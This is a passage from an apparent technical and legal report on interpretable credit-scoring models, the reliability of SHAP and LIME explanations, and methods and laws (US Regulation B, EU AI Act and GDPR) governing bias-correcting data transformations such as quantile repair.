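*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets, and the EBM had the highest average AUC. Its lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. The published averages imply that its average AUC on the 24 real datasets was about 0.001 lower than that of LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

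In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a US health survey of 442,067 people to train ten models to identify those who had had a heart attack. In the main comparison, the best and worst models' scores differed by only 0.0045. Removing two columns that recorded a heart diagnosis and a chest scan, both likely to follow heart disease, had lowered every model's score by about 0.05. The choice of columns therefore affected the scores about ten times as much as the choice of model.

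The strongest evidence for complex models in credit comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. They predicted credit card default from a national credit bureau's records.

| Data | Interpretable model | AUC | Complex model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tabular datasets | EBM | 0.919 | LightGBM | 0.917 |
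| Heart attacks, health survey | EBM | 0.843 | TabICL, a pretrained neural network | 0.844 |
| Heart attacks, health survey | Logistic regression | 0.841 | CatBoost, boosted trees | 0.844 |
| Credit card default | Logistic regression, 44 columns | 0.820 | XGBoost, boosted trees, 652 columns | 0.871 |

A gap of 0.051 is large for a lender. Out of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower, XGBoost would rank about five more correctly. But the comparison only partly tested Rudin's claim. The researchers chose the 44 columns automatically, and the credit bureau required them to hide some column names, which limited how far anyone could refine the data by hand as Rudin recommends. One participating company also built a model on 20 columns for greater transparency. The researchers do not identify its score, but the weakest of the companies' six models reached 0.844, so the 20-column model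 closed at least 0.024 of the gap, or nearly half.

Very simple models can do much worse elsewhere. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. On one of its datasets, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974. A decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932.

A bank that gets a poor result from logistic regression should therefore try an EBM or a similar model on the same columns before concluding that it needs a black box. If the remaining gap is as small as in the 2026 comparisons, the interpretable model is the better choice for a regulated decision. If the gap is closer to 0.05, the bank has a serious case for the black box, provided it can explain the model well.

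### Testing explanation tools on credit models

Two post hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, dominate in lending. LIME generates many slightly altered copies of one person's file, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP divides a prediction among the columns using Shapley values, an idea from game theory.

Suppose a typical approved customer has a 5% predicted risk of default. Giving that customer the applicant's missed payments raises the risk to 11%. Giving the customer only the applicant's short credit history raises it to 7%, and giving the customer both raises it to 17%. Missed payments add 6 points if we change them first and 10 if we change them second, so their Shapley value is the average, 8. Credit history adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the 12-point difference. With hundreds of columns, there are too many possible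 orders to try, so software has to approximate the values.

Blattner and colleagues tested explanation tools on 3,000 applicants whom the study treated as refused because their predicted risk of default was above 10%. The four main models were a logistic regression, a small neural network, XGBoost and a larger neural network. Five companies and four open-source tools each named four columns as the drivers of each refusal. Six of the nine used SHAP and three used LIME.

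Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests of fidelity, meaning how accurately a tool identifies what drives the model. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values in the four named columns. If those columns drove the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too. In the second test, they changed the four columns in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They ran both tests on randomly chosen columns for comparison.

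| Average result | SHAP, largest positive values | LIME | Random columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: lookalikes accepted | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: change in predicted risk | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
| Complex models: applicants who then pass | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: lookalikes accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: change in predicted risk | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
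| Logistic regression: applicants who then pass | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The best SHAP tools clearly found relevant columns, even in models with hundreds of inputs. LIME did little better than chance on the complex models, but it beat SHAP in the second test on logistic regression, perhaps because LIME itself fits a linear model.

Small choices in how a company used a tool also mattered. The four SHAP entries in the table ranked columns by how much they raised the applicant's risk. Two other SHAP entries ranked them by the size of the effect in either direction, so they could name a column that had helped the applicant. With those entries, the complex models accepted between 15% and 24% of lookalikes. A bank's validator therefore needs to know how the bank ranks columns, as well as that it uses SHAP.

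Even good tools often identified different columns. For the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools had on average only 1.8 of their four columns in common, compared with 2.4 for logistic regression. Two LIME tools had 0.3 in common. Complex models spread weight over many similar inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and different tools may select different ones. When the researchers grouped columns by type of information, agreement between the better SHAP tools rose to about 2.3 out of four.

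These results support a limited version of the reply to Rudin, that a carefully chosen tool can identify columns that matter to a refusal. The tests do not show that it finds the most important ones, and in most cases changing all four columns did not reverse the decision.

### Explanations compared with a known answer

Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to their EBM, which shows exactly how much each input contributes, and compared the tools' rankings of inputs with the true ranking. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, a general-purpose version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, and about six of the ten inputs it ranked highest belonged in the true top ten. Adding a post hoc tool to an interpretable model can therefore make the explanation worse. These rankings covered the whole population,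 so they don't measure how often the tools would give an individual applicant the wrong reasons.

The explanation also depends on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. Explanations of tree-based and linear models differed systematically in how much they attributed to each input, even when the models made the same predictions. This held for both SHAP and LIME. A bank that replaces its model with an equally accurate one of another type may therefore give the same applicant new reasons for the same refusal, and each set of reasons could be accurate for its own model. The reasons may still change if the bank uses an interpretable model, but the bank can then see what has changed.

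Researchers disagree about how to measure an explanation's accuracy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the factors an explanation names would keep the score high on their own, and comprehensiveness, which tests how far the score falls without them. In an invented case, an applicant has three weak entries. The table gives the model's probability of refusal when we replace some of them with an approved customer's values.

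| Weak entries left in the file | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Missed payments, short history, low income | 90% |
| Short history, low income | 88% |
| Missed payments, low income | 82% |
| Missed payments only | 80% |
| Short history only | 40% |

If the bank can name only one reason, it would choose missed payments under sufficiency, because they keep the probability at 80% on their own. Under comprehensiveness it would choose short history, because correcting that lowers the probability by 8 points, while correcting missed payments lowers it by only 2. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. Comprehensiveness is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. A bank should choose its measure before it compares tools, since otherwise it could pick whichever measure favours the tool it already has.

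### An explanation that hides the use of race

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models designed to discriminate and to hide it from explanation tools. LIME and SHAP both work by feeding a model artificial variations of a person's file, which often look unlike any real person's data. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish real files from artificial ones. The system decided by race when the detector classified a file as real, and otherwise used a second model that ignored race. On datasets including COMPAS, the tools then reported harmless inputs as the main drivers of the system's decisions.

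*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that such an explanation is faithful to the stand-in model instead of the one in use. Similar errors can arise without deception. When a model uses both a protected characteristic and its proxies, an explanation tool may divide the influence among them according to their correlations. The effect of sex could then appear as separate effects of marital status, occupation and working hours, each too small to make a list of four reasons.

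An auditor should therefore not accept a clean explanation as proof that a model ignores a protected characteristic. The survey recommends either inspecting the model itself or accepting that a post hoc audit cannot certify fairness. The auditor should also compare recorded decisions on real applicants across groups, because a system that hides discrimination from an audit must still discriminate on real files to have any effect. If the lender only lets the auditor submit test files, the auditor cannot know whether the same model decides real cases.

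Interpretable models make this inspection easier but are not fairer by default. In the heart attack study, the EBM detected 75% of women's cases and 89% of men's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. The EBM's terms showed how sex combined with age, general health and smoking. Deleting every term that contained sex removed only about two thirds of the gap, which suggests that other inputs acted as proxies for sex.

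### An interpretable model is only as readable as its inputs

Rudin's case for interpretable models assumes meaningful columns, and a fair representation may not have any. Suppose the bank turns each file into a hidden code and then fits this scorecard:

- Start with 50 points.
- Add 15 if dimension 2 is above 0.4.
- Subtract 12 if dimension 7 is above 0.6.

Anyone can follow the scorecard's arithmetic, but it doesn't show what about the applicant led to her score, and a validator cannot judge whether dimension 7 should lower a score. The bank would need a post hoc explanation to trace the result back to her income and credit history, so it would lose the advantage of choosing a scorecard.

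The researchers in the FinRegLab study faced a version of this problem. The tools could identify which columns mattered, but some of the column names were hidden, so the researchers could not translate the results into the reasons that lenders give applicants. The credit bureau knew the names of those columns, whereas the dimensions of a hidden code have no names at all. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that existing tools cannot directly identify features that a complex model has created internally.

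The name of a corrected column can mislead readers. In the car loan example, a reader who mistakes the corrected "credit history" for the applicant's real history will misread even the simplest scorecard.

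## Deciding whether the data may and should be transformed

The bank in the car loan example could leave its columns unchanged and narrow the gap between men and women by other means. Each column would keep its ordinary meaning, and the bank would not have to explain a corrected credit history. Transforming the data is therefore worth considering only if it achieves something the alternatives cannot and the law allows it.

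### The alternatives to transforming the data

The simplest alternative is to drop a variable. Reviewers can read the remaining variables as before, and the bank needs its customers' sex only to work out which variable to drop. But the dropped variable can often be approximated from the others. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, give an example from insurance, where Colorado has restricted the use of features such as credit scores. An insurer that removes the score can still approximate it from mortgage payment history, credit limits and the age of a customer's accounts.

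A bank can also train many models and, among those that predict about equally well, choose the one with the smallest gap between men and women. Lenders call this model a less discriminatory algorithm. The bank uses sex only to compare finished models. The invented results below include the adverse impact ratio, which is the women's approval rate divided by the men's.

| Model | AUC | Men approved | Women approved | Adverse impact ratio |
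|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.840 | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Without credit history | 0.826 | 50% | 39% | 0.78 |
| Best of 2,000 candidates | 0.838 | 49% | 40% | 0.82 |

The choice depends on how much accuracy the bank will give up. If it accepts a 2% loss, both alternatives qualify. If it accepts 1%, only the third model does, and if it accepts none, it keeps the original. The bank should also check the selected model on new applicants, because the best of 2,000 candidates probably came out ahead partly by chance.

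A third option is to constrain the training, usually by adding a penalty for unequal results:

minimise prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ puts more emphasis on closing the gap. The inputs don't change. The bank usually needs each person's sex to train the model but not to score new applicants. However, the model's weights no longer reflect risk alone. Missed payments might lower an applicant's score by less than the repayment data justify, and the only explanation the bank could give a validator is that the penalty had that effect.

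Dong and Quan propose a constraint of this kind for insurance, but keep the sensitive characteristic as an input. They want two policyholders who differ only in that characteristic to pay the same price. This is a weak test for proxies, because a model that never receives a person's sex passes it automatically, even if it relies on the entry "wife".

Finally, the bank can adjust the outputs. Hardt and colleagues showed how to achieve equality of opportunity by giving each group its own cut-off. Anyone can read the columns, the score and the adjustment, but the bank must know each applicant's sex when it decides.

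| Intervention | What a reviewer can still read | Protected characteristic needed in training? | Needed at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a variable | All remaining columns | No, only to choose the variable | No |
| Search for a less discriminatory model | All columns the chosen model uses | No, only to compare trained models | No |
| Constrain training | All columns, though their weights no longer reflect risk alone | Yes | Usually not |
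| Adjust outputs | All columns, the score and the adjustment | No, only to set the cut-offs | Yes |
| Transform into corrected columns | Familiar names with changed values | Yes, to build the transformation | Depends on the method |
| Transform into a hidden code | No familiar inputs | Yes, to build the transformation | Depends on the method |

A bank with a single scoring model should search first, because a search can narrow the gap without changing what the data mean. Transforming the data makes more sense when many teams or companies use the same data, since each would otherwise have to run its own search.

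### What US lenders do in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people, who described a much narrower set of methods than researchers have developed. Lenders first rate each model by risk, and they test most closely the models that most directly affect customers. A former regulator said reviewers often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists when they check each one for an intuitive link to creditworthiness. Green variables have a clear and defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and modellers may not use red ones.

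A corrected column doesn't fit easily into these lists. "Length of credit history" would probably be on the green list. If the correction depends on the applicant's sex, the corrected column arguably belongs on the red list, even though its name is the same. A reviewer who checks only names would miss this.

When a model shows a disparity, the usual remedy is drop-one analysis, which means removing one input, retraining the model, recording the effect, and repeating this for the next input. The former regulator said this "tends to be as far as companies go". It works poorly when inputs overlap, because removing one changes little while the others remain. One engineer called it an old-school method that no longer works.

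A few firms did much more. Some trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. One engineer's firm had used generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, and the engineer thought this far more effective than drop-one analysis. This is encouraging for learned transformations, some of which use similar training, but it is one person's account, without figures.

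Many firms would accept almost no loss of accuracy to reduce a disparity. According to one outside specialist, some modellers rejected any alternative that scored below 0.5, even 0.49, on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The specialist pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination.

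Most lenders also keep group data away from the people who build the models. A separate compliance team holds the data and runs the tests. One engineer said that modellers whose model had failed were told to change it but could not see the analysis, so they did not know what to fix. Another institution gave its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limited the number of runs, because someone who tried 150 versions could work out demographic information indirectly.

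A transformation could suit this arrangement. The compliance team would build it and give the modellers the transformed files, but must withhold the raw ones. If every woman's corrected credit history is 1.5 years longer than her raw one, anyone with both files can tell who is a woman.

The separation exists because lenders fear that using group data to build a model is disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree, though they leave the legal argument to other work. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators and finished before the CFPB changed its rules in 2026.

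### When a correction is itself disparate treatment

Suppose the bank adds 1.5 years to every woman's credit history and subtracts 1.5 years from every man's, and still gives one point per corrected year. If r is the score an applicant would get with her or his raw history, the bank approves

- a woman if r + 1.5 ≥ 60, so r must be at least 58.5
- a man if r − 1.5 ≥ 60, so r must be at least 61.5

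The bank therefore approves a woman whose raw score is 59 and refuses a man whose raw score is 60.5. It has set separate cut-offs for men and women, although its scorecard shows only one. In any scorecard that adds up weighted columns, adding an amount c to one group's values in a column with weight w lowers that group's cut-off by w × c.

US law generally disfavors this. ECOA forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, and the man could show that the bank would have approved him if he were a woman. Employment law is more explicit. Since 1991, Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer that corrected candidates' test scores by sex would break that rule even if the correction made hiring fairer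 overall.

The bank could reply that women's credit histories are shorter on average, perhaps because more family accounts were in their husbands' names. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city had made female employees pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the court held that the law protects individuals, and many women do not live longer than the average man. A woman who has had her own accounts since she was 18 would get the same 1.5 years as a woman whose accounts were all in her husband's name.

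Regulation B already gives the second woman a better remedy. If a creditor uses credit history, she can ask it to consider her husband's accounts, provided she can show that they reflect her own creditworthiness. This corrects her record using facts about her, and the credit history variable keeps its meaning.

A transformation can also avoid using sex at decision time. The bank would use data on sex to build the transformation, then apply one rule to everyone, so a man and a woman with identical raw files would get identical corrected files. This looks much safer because no applicant's own sex affects the result.

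Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) criticised this compromise in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* If the other columns reveal sex perfectly, a model that uses sex only in training can reproduce any rule that uses it openly. If they reveal it imperfectly, the model favours people who resemble the typical woman. In one simulation, an employer had hired on work experience alone, and men had more of it. A model trained to equalise hiring between men and women favoured applicants with long hair, which was irrelevant to the job. This helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women.

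Lipton and colleagues also showed that separate cut-offs give the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. They concluded that an organisation that wants to reduce a disparity does better to use the characteristic openly. This is a strong technical argument, but it doesn't make separate cut-offs legal. A court that accepted it might even treat training-only methods as disguised disparate treatment and forbid them along with separate cut-offs.

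Some legal scholars think the courts should allow more use of race in building models. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that we should not assume that taking race into account is discrimination against white people. She reasons that building a model involves many choices, none of them neutral, and that nobody is entitled to the version of the model that happened to come first. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that a designer may sometimes use race to decide which other traits a model should consider.

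Kim's argument works well when a bank is choosing between finished models, since a man rejected under the new model can't easily claim a right to the old one. The argument is weaker when the bank adjusts his own file, because it is then changing his credit history because of his sex. A US bank that does this at decision time would probably lose in court. A transformation that uses sex only in training is easier to defend, but the law on it is unsettled.

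### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Until recently, US lenders had a legal reason to look for fairer models even if they had no intention of discriminating. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, since 1977. Under the old test, as described in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a neutral practice that fell more heavily on one group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably meet as well by means with less disparate impact. That last condition led lenders to search for less discriminatory algorithms.

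The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the effects test and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise it. The CFPB's main argument is that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, and ECOA has no such language. It gives less weight to congressional reports from 1975 and 1976 that support an effects test. It also worries that fear of liability leads creditors to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies, which ECOA was meant to stop.

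The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Many critics argued that ECOA does contain language about effects and that disparate impact claims matter more as lenders adopt complex models.

The new rule makes a sex-based correction harder to defend, though it does not forbid a bank from looking for a fairer model. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. A lender could have tried a similar defence under ECOA, but it makes little sense if ECOA imposes no such liability.

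The CFPB also removed another possible justification. ECOA lets for-profit lenders run special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, but these lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The law firm adds that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. Several of Black and colleagues' interviewees said that regulators' examinations had motivated their work more than private lawsuits had, so many lenders may now search less.

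Some liability remains. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that neutral criteria can still violate ECOA in narrower circumstances, chiefly when a creditor deliberately uses them as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Applicants can also sue and argue that the CFPB has misread the act, which is a question for the courts. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

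The CFPB says no court has specifically held that ECOA covers disparate impact, while Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. They could both be right if judges have let such claims proceed without ruling directly on the question. ECOA protects creditors who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. But relying heavily on this protection is risky, because applicants generally have five years to sue and a new administration could restore the old test within that time.

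Mortgages are different, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this act allows disparate impact claims. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave interpretation to the courts. The proposal was still pending in August, and the 2015 ruling will stand even if HUD adopts it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) covers what remains under this act and state law. The Fair Housing Act does not cover ordinary car loans. Some car dealers that lend directly are subject to the Federal Reserve's separate version of Regulation B, which the CFPB cannot amend.

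State law varies, and lenders are contesting it. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule that covers home lending, among other things. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). State officials have named credit history and minimum income requirements among the practices the rule covers. The association argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled by 4 September. In this argument, the association overlooks the option of searching for a model with less disparate impact, which does not require a lender to consider any applicant's race when it decides.

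Two groups of plaintiffs have challenged the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington on 27 May with another non-profit and two fair lending consultancies (NFHA, 2026). They argue, among other things, that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They also dispute the appointment of the CFPB's acting director. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The dispute was still ongoing then, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

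A lender that builds a transformation now should therefore keep measuring disparities and avoid any method that works only if one side wins.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias in the EU

In the EU, the GDPR forbids organisations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. A lender may therefore be unable to find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority. Article 4a of the amended AI Act provides a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias.

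The original AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. In 2026, the European Union extended it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI, because they can cause bias too. For these newly covered groups, the bias must be likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias.

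All users must show that the processing is strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
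- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Sex and age are not special categories, so the bank in the car loan example would need only an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR to correct for sex. It would need Article 4a, or another exception, to correct for ethnic origin.

The conditions are easier to meet when a transformation needs sensitive data only in training. A lender could collect ethnic origin for a sample of customers, build the transformation and delete the sensitive data. A method that needs each new applicant's ethnic origin is much harder to justify. The lender would have to keep collecting it indefinitely, and would struggle to show that this was strictly necessary if a training-only method worked nearly as well. The ban on access by others is also a problem for a credit bureau that wants to build a transformation using ethnic data held by its client banks.

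Article 4a requires the lender to delete the sensitive data, but the lender may need to keep both the raw and corrected values to explain its decision. If the correction depends directly on ethnic origin, the difference between the two values reveals that origin. The easiest solution is to use a transformation that applies the same rule to every file.

Article 4a also does not permit treating people unequally. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The same objection would apply to an insurer that corrected its customers' data by sex and so charged a man and a woman with identical raw data different premiums.

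### Whether a corrected income is accurate

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". If the loan applicant's corrected monthly income of $3,350 is read as a statement of what she earns, it is $250 too high.

The bank's best defence is the phrase about purposes. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate's right to see his exam script, the CJEU held that wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because the script exists to record what the candidate knew at the time. The bank could similarly argue that its corrected figure exists to produce a fair score, not to record what she earns. Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, organisations should use suitable statistical methods and prevent discriminatory effects, which helps the bank a little.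 But they should also correct factors that make personal data inaccurate.

This defence depends on how the bank labels and uses the adjusted figure. The bank probably satisfies the accuracy principle if it stores the figure beside the actual income, calls it "income adjusted for scoring" and uses it only in the score. Calling it "monthly income" would probably violate the principle, especially if another team later used it to decide how much the applicant can afford to repay, because that team would be treating $3,350 as money she has. The courts do not appear to have ruled on this, so the bank should keep the original figure and prevent anyone from using the adjusted one for other purposes.

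Labeling a correction well does not make it right for its stated purpose. Suppose the bank describes the extra $250 as compensation for income that women's files tend to omit. If this applicant's file omits nothing, she or a competing applicant could still object that the figure is inaccurate. The bank would be safer describing the adjustment as a change to the scoring method than as a better estimate of her income.

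### Five questions to ask before transforming the data

An organisation can take these questions in order.

1. **Is there a gap that needs correcting, and which law covers it?** Measure the gap in actual decisions, using a measure chosen in advance. The answer may differ for a US car loan, a US mortgage, a job and a European insurance policy.
2. **Can the organisation narrow the gap without changing what the columns mean?** Fix errors in individual records, then search widely for a less discriminatory model, with a stated limit on lost accuracy. If this works and only one model uses the data, there is no need for a transformation.
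3. **Would the transformation use the protected characteristic of each new applicant?** In US credit or hiring, the organisation should not go ahead with such a method. It should look for one that applies the same rule to every file, and take legal advice on the use of group data in training.
4. **May the organisation use the group data it needs to build and test the transformation?** In the EU, this means checking Article 4a for special categories and an ordinary legal basis for sex or age. A US lender that infers the characteristic should also consider how errors in its estimates would affect the correction.
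5. **Can it label the corrected values honestly and explain them to everyone who will rely on them?** If it can't, it should keep the raw columns and consider constraining the training instead.

The bank in the example has one scorecard and corrects each file according to the applicant's sex. If its search produces a model like the third model in the invented results, it should stop at the second question. Otherwise it should stop at the third question, because its current correction sets a separate cut-off for each sex.

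## Correcting columns with a stated statistical rule

An organisation that has worked through the five questions and still wants to transform its data can start with a rule that fits in a line or two, so that a validator can check the correction without studying a trained network. The rules below use each new person's group, so most US lenders and employers could not safely apply them to live decisions. But they make it easy to see what correction does to a column called "income".

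### Quantile repair

Quantile repair gives people who hold the same rank in different groups the same value. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed it as a way of removing group differences from a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. For one column, the steps are:

1. Sort the people in each group and note each person's rank.
2. At each rank, take the median of the groups' values. With two groups, the median is the midpoint.
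3. Replace each person's value with the median for their rank.

Suppose a bank has five customers in group A and five in group B, with these monthly incomes:

| Rank in group | Group A | Group B | Corrected income, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 3 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $4,500 |
| 5 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $5,500 |

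Both groups now have the same five values, so this column alone gives no information about which group a person belongs to. With any cut-off on corrected income, the bank approves the same number of people from each group. The order within each group hasn't changed, so the bank can still prefer higher earners to lower earners in the same group.

After the correction, the figures are no longer incomes. An income of $3,000 becomes $2,500 in group A, where it is the second lowest, and $3,500 in group B, where it is in the middle. The corrected column shows a person's rank within a group, in units of money. A credit officer who sees $3,500 must know the customer's group to tell whether the real income is $4,000 or $3,000.

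Corrections can be large when groups differ in spread as well as in average. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625, a change of 125 points for each.

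A bank can also apply the repair at partial strength:

corrected value = (1 − λ) × raw value + λ × fully repaired value

At half strength, λ = 0.5, an income of $3,000 becomes $2,750 in group A and $3,250 in group B. The gap between the group averages falls from $1,000 to $500. The corrected figures are closer to what people earn than they would be after full repair, but they still carry some information about group membership. The strength of the repair also doesn't reliably predict how much fairer the decisions will be. In some of Feldman and colleagues' tests, a partial repair overshot and gave the previously disadvantaged group the higher rate of favourable decisions. A bank that chooses λ = 0.5 still has to measure the resulting gap in decisions.

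How much predictive information survives repair depends heavily on the data. Feldman and colleagues scored a model by averaging its accuracy on people with good outcomes and on people with bad ones. On the Adult census data, full repair by sex lowered the score only from about 74% to 72%. On the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 people, full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the datasets, since other fairness methods showed the same decline.

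When groups differ in size, Feldman and colleagues sort each larger group into as many buckets as the smallest group has members and use the median of each bucket. To correct for race and sex together, they treat each combination as its own group. On the Adult data, this reduced accuracy about as much as whichever separate repair reduced it more, but a smaller dataset might have too few people in some combinations. They repair each column separately, which can leave information about group membership in combinations of columns.

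### Removing group averages by regression

Another approach is to fit a regression that predicts income from group membership alone, then keep the part of each income that the regression fails to predict. For the ten customers above, the regression is

predicted income = 4,000 − 1,000 × b

where b is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The predictions are simply the group averages, $4,000 and $3,000. The bank subtracts the prediction from each income and adds back the overall average of $3,500, so that the result still looks like an income:

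corrected income = income − group average + 3,500

This subtracts $500 from every income in group A and adds $500 to every income in group B. An income of $3,000 again becomes $2,500 in A and $3,500 in B, and incomes in both groups again range from $1,500 to $5,500. The two rules give the same results because group B's incomes are group A's incomes lowered by $1,000.

They differ when the groups' income distributions have different shapes. Suppose group B instead earns $1,000, $1,500, $3,000, $3,500 and $6,000. Its average is still $3,000, so regression still adds $500 to each income.

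| Rank | Raw, A | Raw, B | Regression, A | Regression, B | Quantile repair, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 | $2,000 | $2,250 |
| 3 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $4,500 | $4,000 | $4,250 |
| 5 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $5,500 | $6,500 | $6,000 |

Regression makes the group averages match, but not the individual values. A cut-off of $2,500 would approve four people in group A and three in group B, and only someone in group B could have a corrected income of $6,500. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method of this kind as making columns independent of the protected characteristic only on average. A scorecard that adds up weighted columns would give both groups the same average score, but not necessarily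 the same approval rate.

Regression is easier to explain, though, because the bank needs only one figure per group. It added $500 to each income in group B and subtracted $500 from each income in group A. Quantile repair changes group B's incomes by $500, $750, $500, $750 and nothing, and the bank can explain these differences only by each person's position in two lists.

Regression also preserves income differences within each group, so if a customer earns $100 more, her corrected income rises by $100. Under quantile repair, the increase depends on her starting income. If the bank interpolates between ranks, an extra $100 raises corrected income by $150 for someone in group B who earns $3,000, but by only $83 for someone in that group who earns $1,500. The bank would have to account for this before telling a customer how much more she needs to earn.

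If the groups' distributions have similar shapes, regression achieves nearly the same fairness as quantile repair and is the better choice. If the shapes differ a lot, only quantile repair removes the difference from the column. Regression also handles a characteristic such as age more easily, because the bank can subtract the credit history it would expect at each age. Quantile repair needs separate groups, so Feldman and colleagues had to divide the German borrowers into young and old at 25.

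### Optimised pre-processing

Neither rule directly limits how much it can change one person's record. In *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) let the organisation set such a limit. An optimiser then chooses the corrections by setting the probability of turning each possible record into each other possible record. The data must be in categories, such as age bands. The method can change the outcomes in the training data as well as the inputs.

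The optimiser looks for the probabilities that alter the dataset as a whole as little as possible, subject to two constraints. The fairness constraint limits the difference in outcome rates between any two groups:

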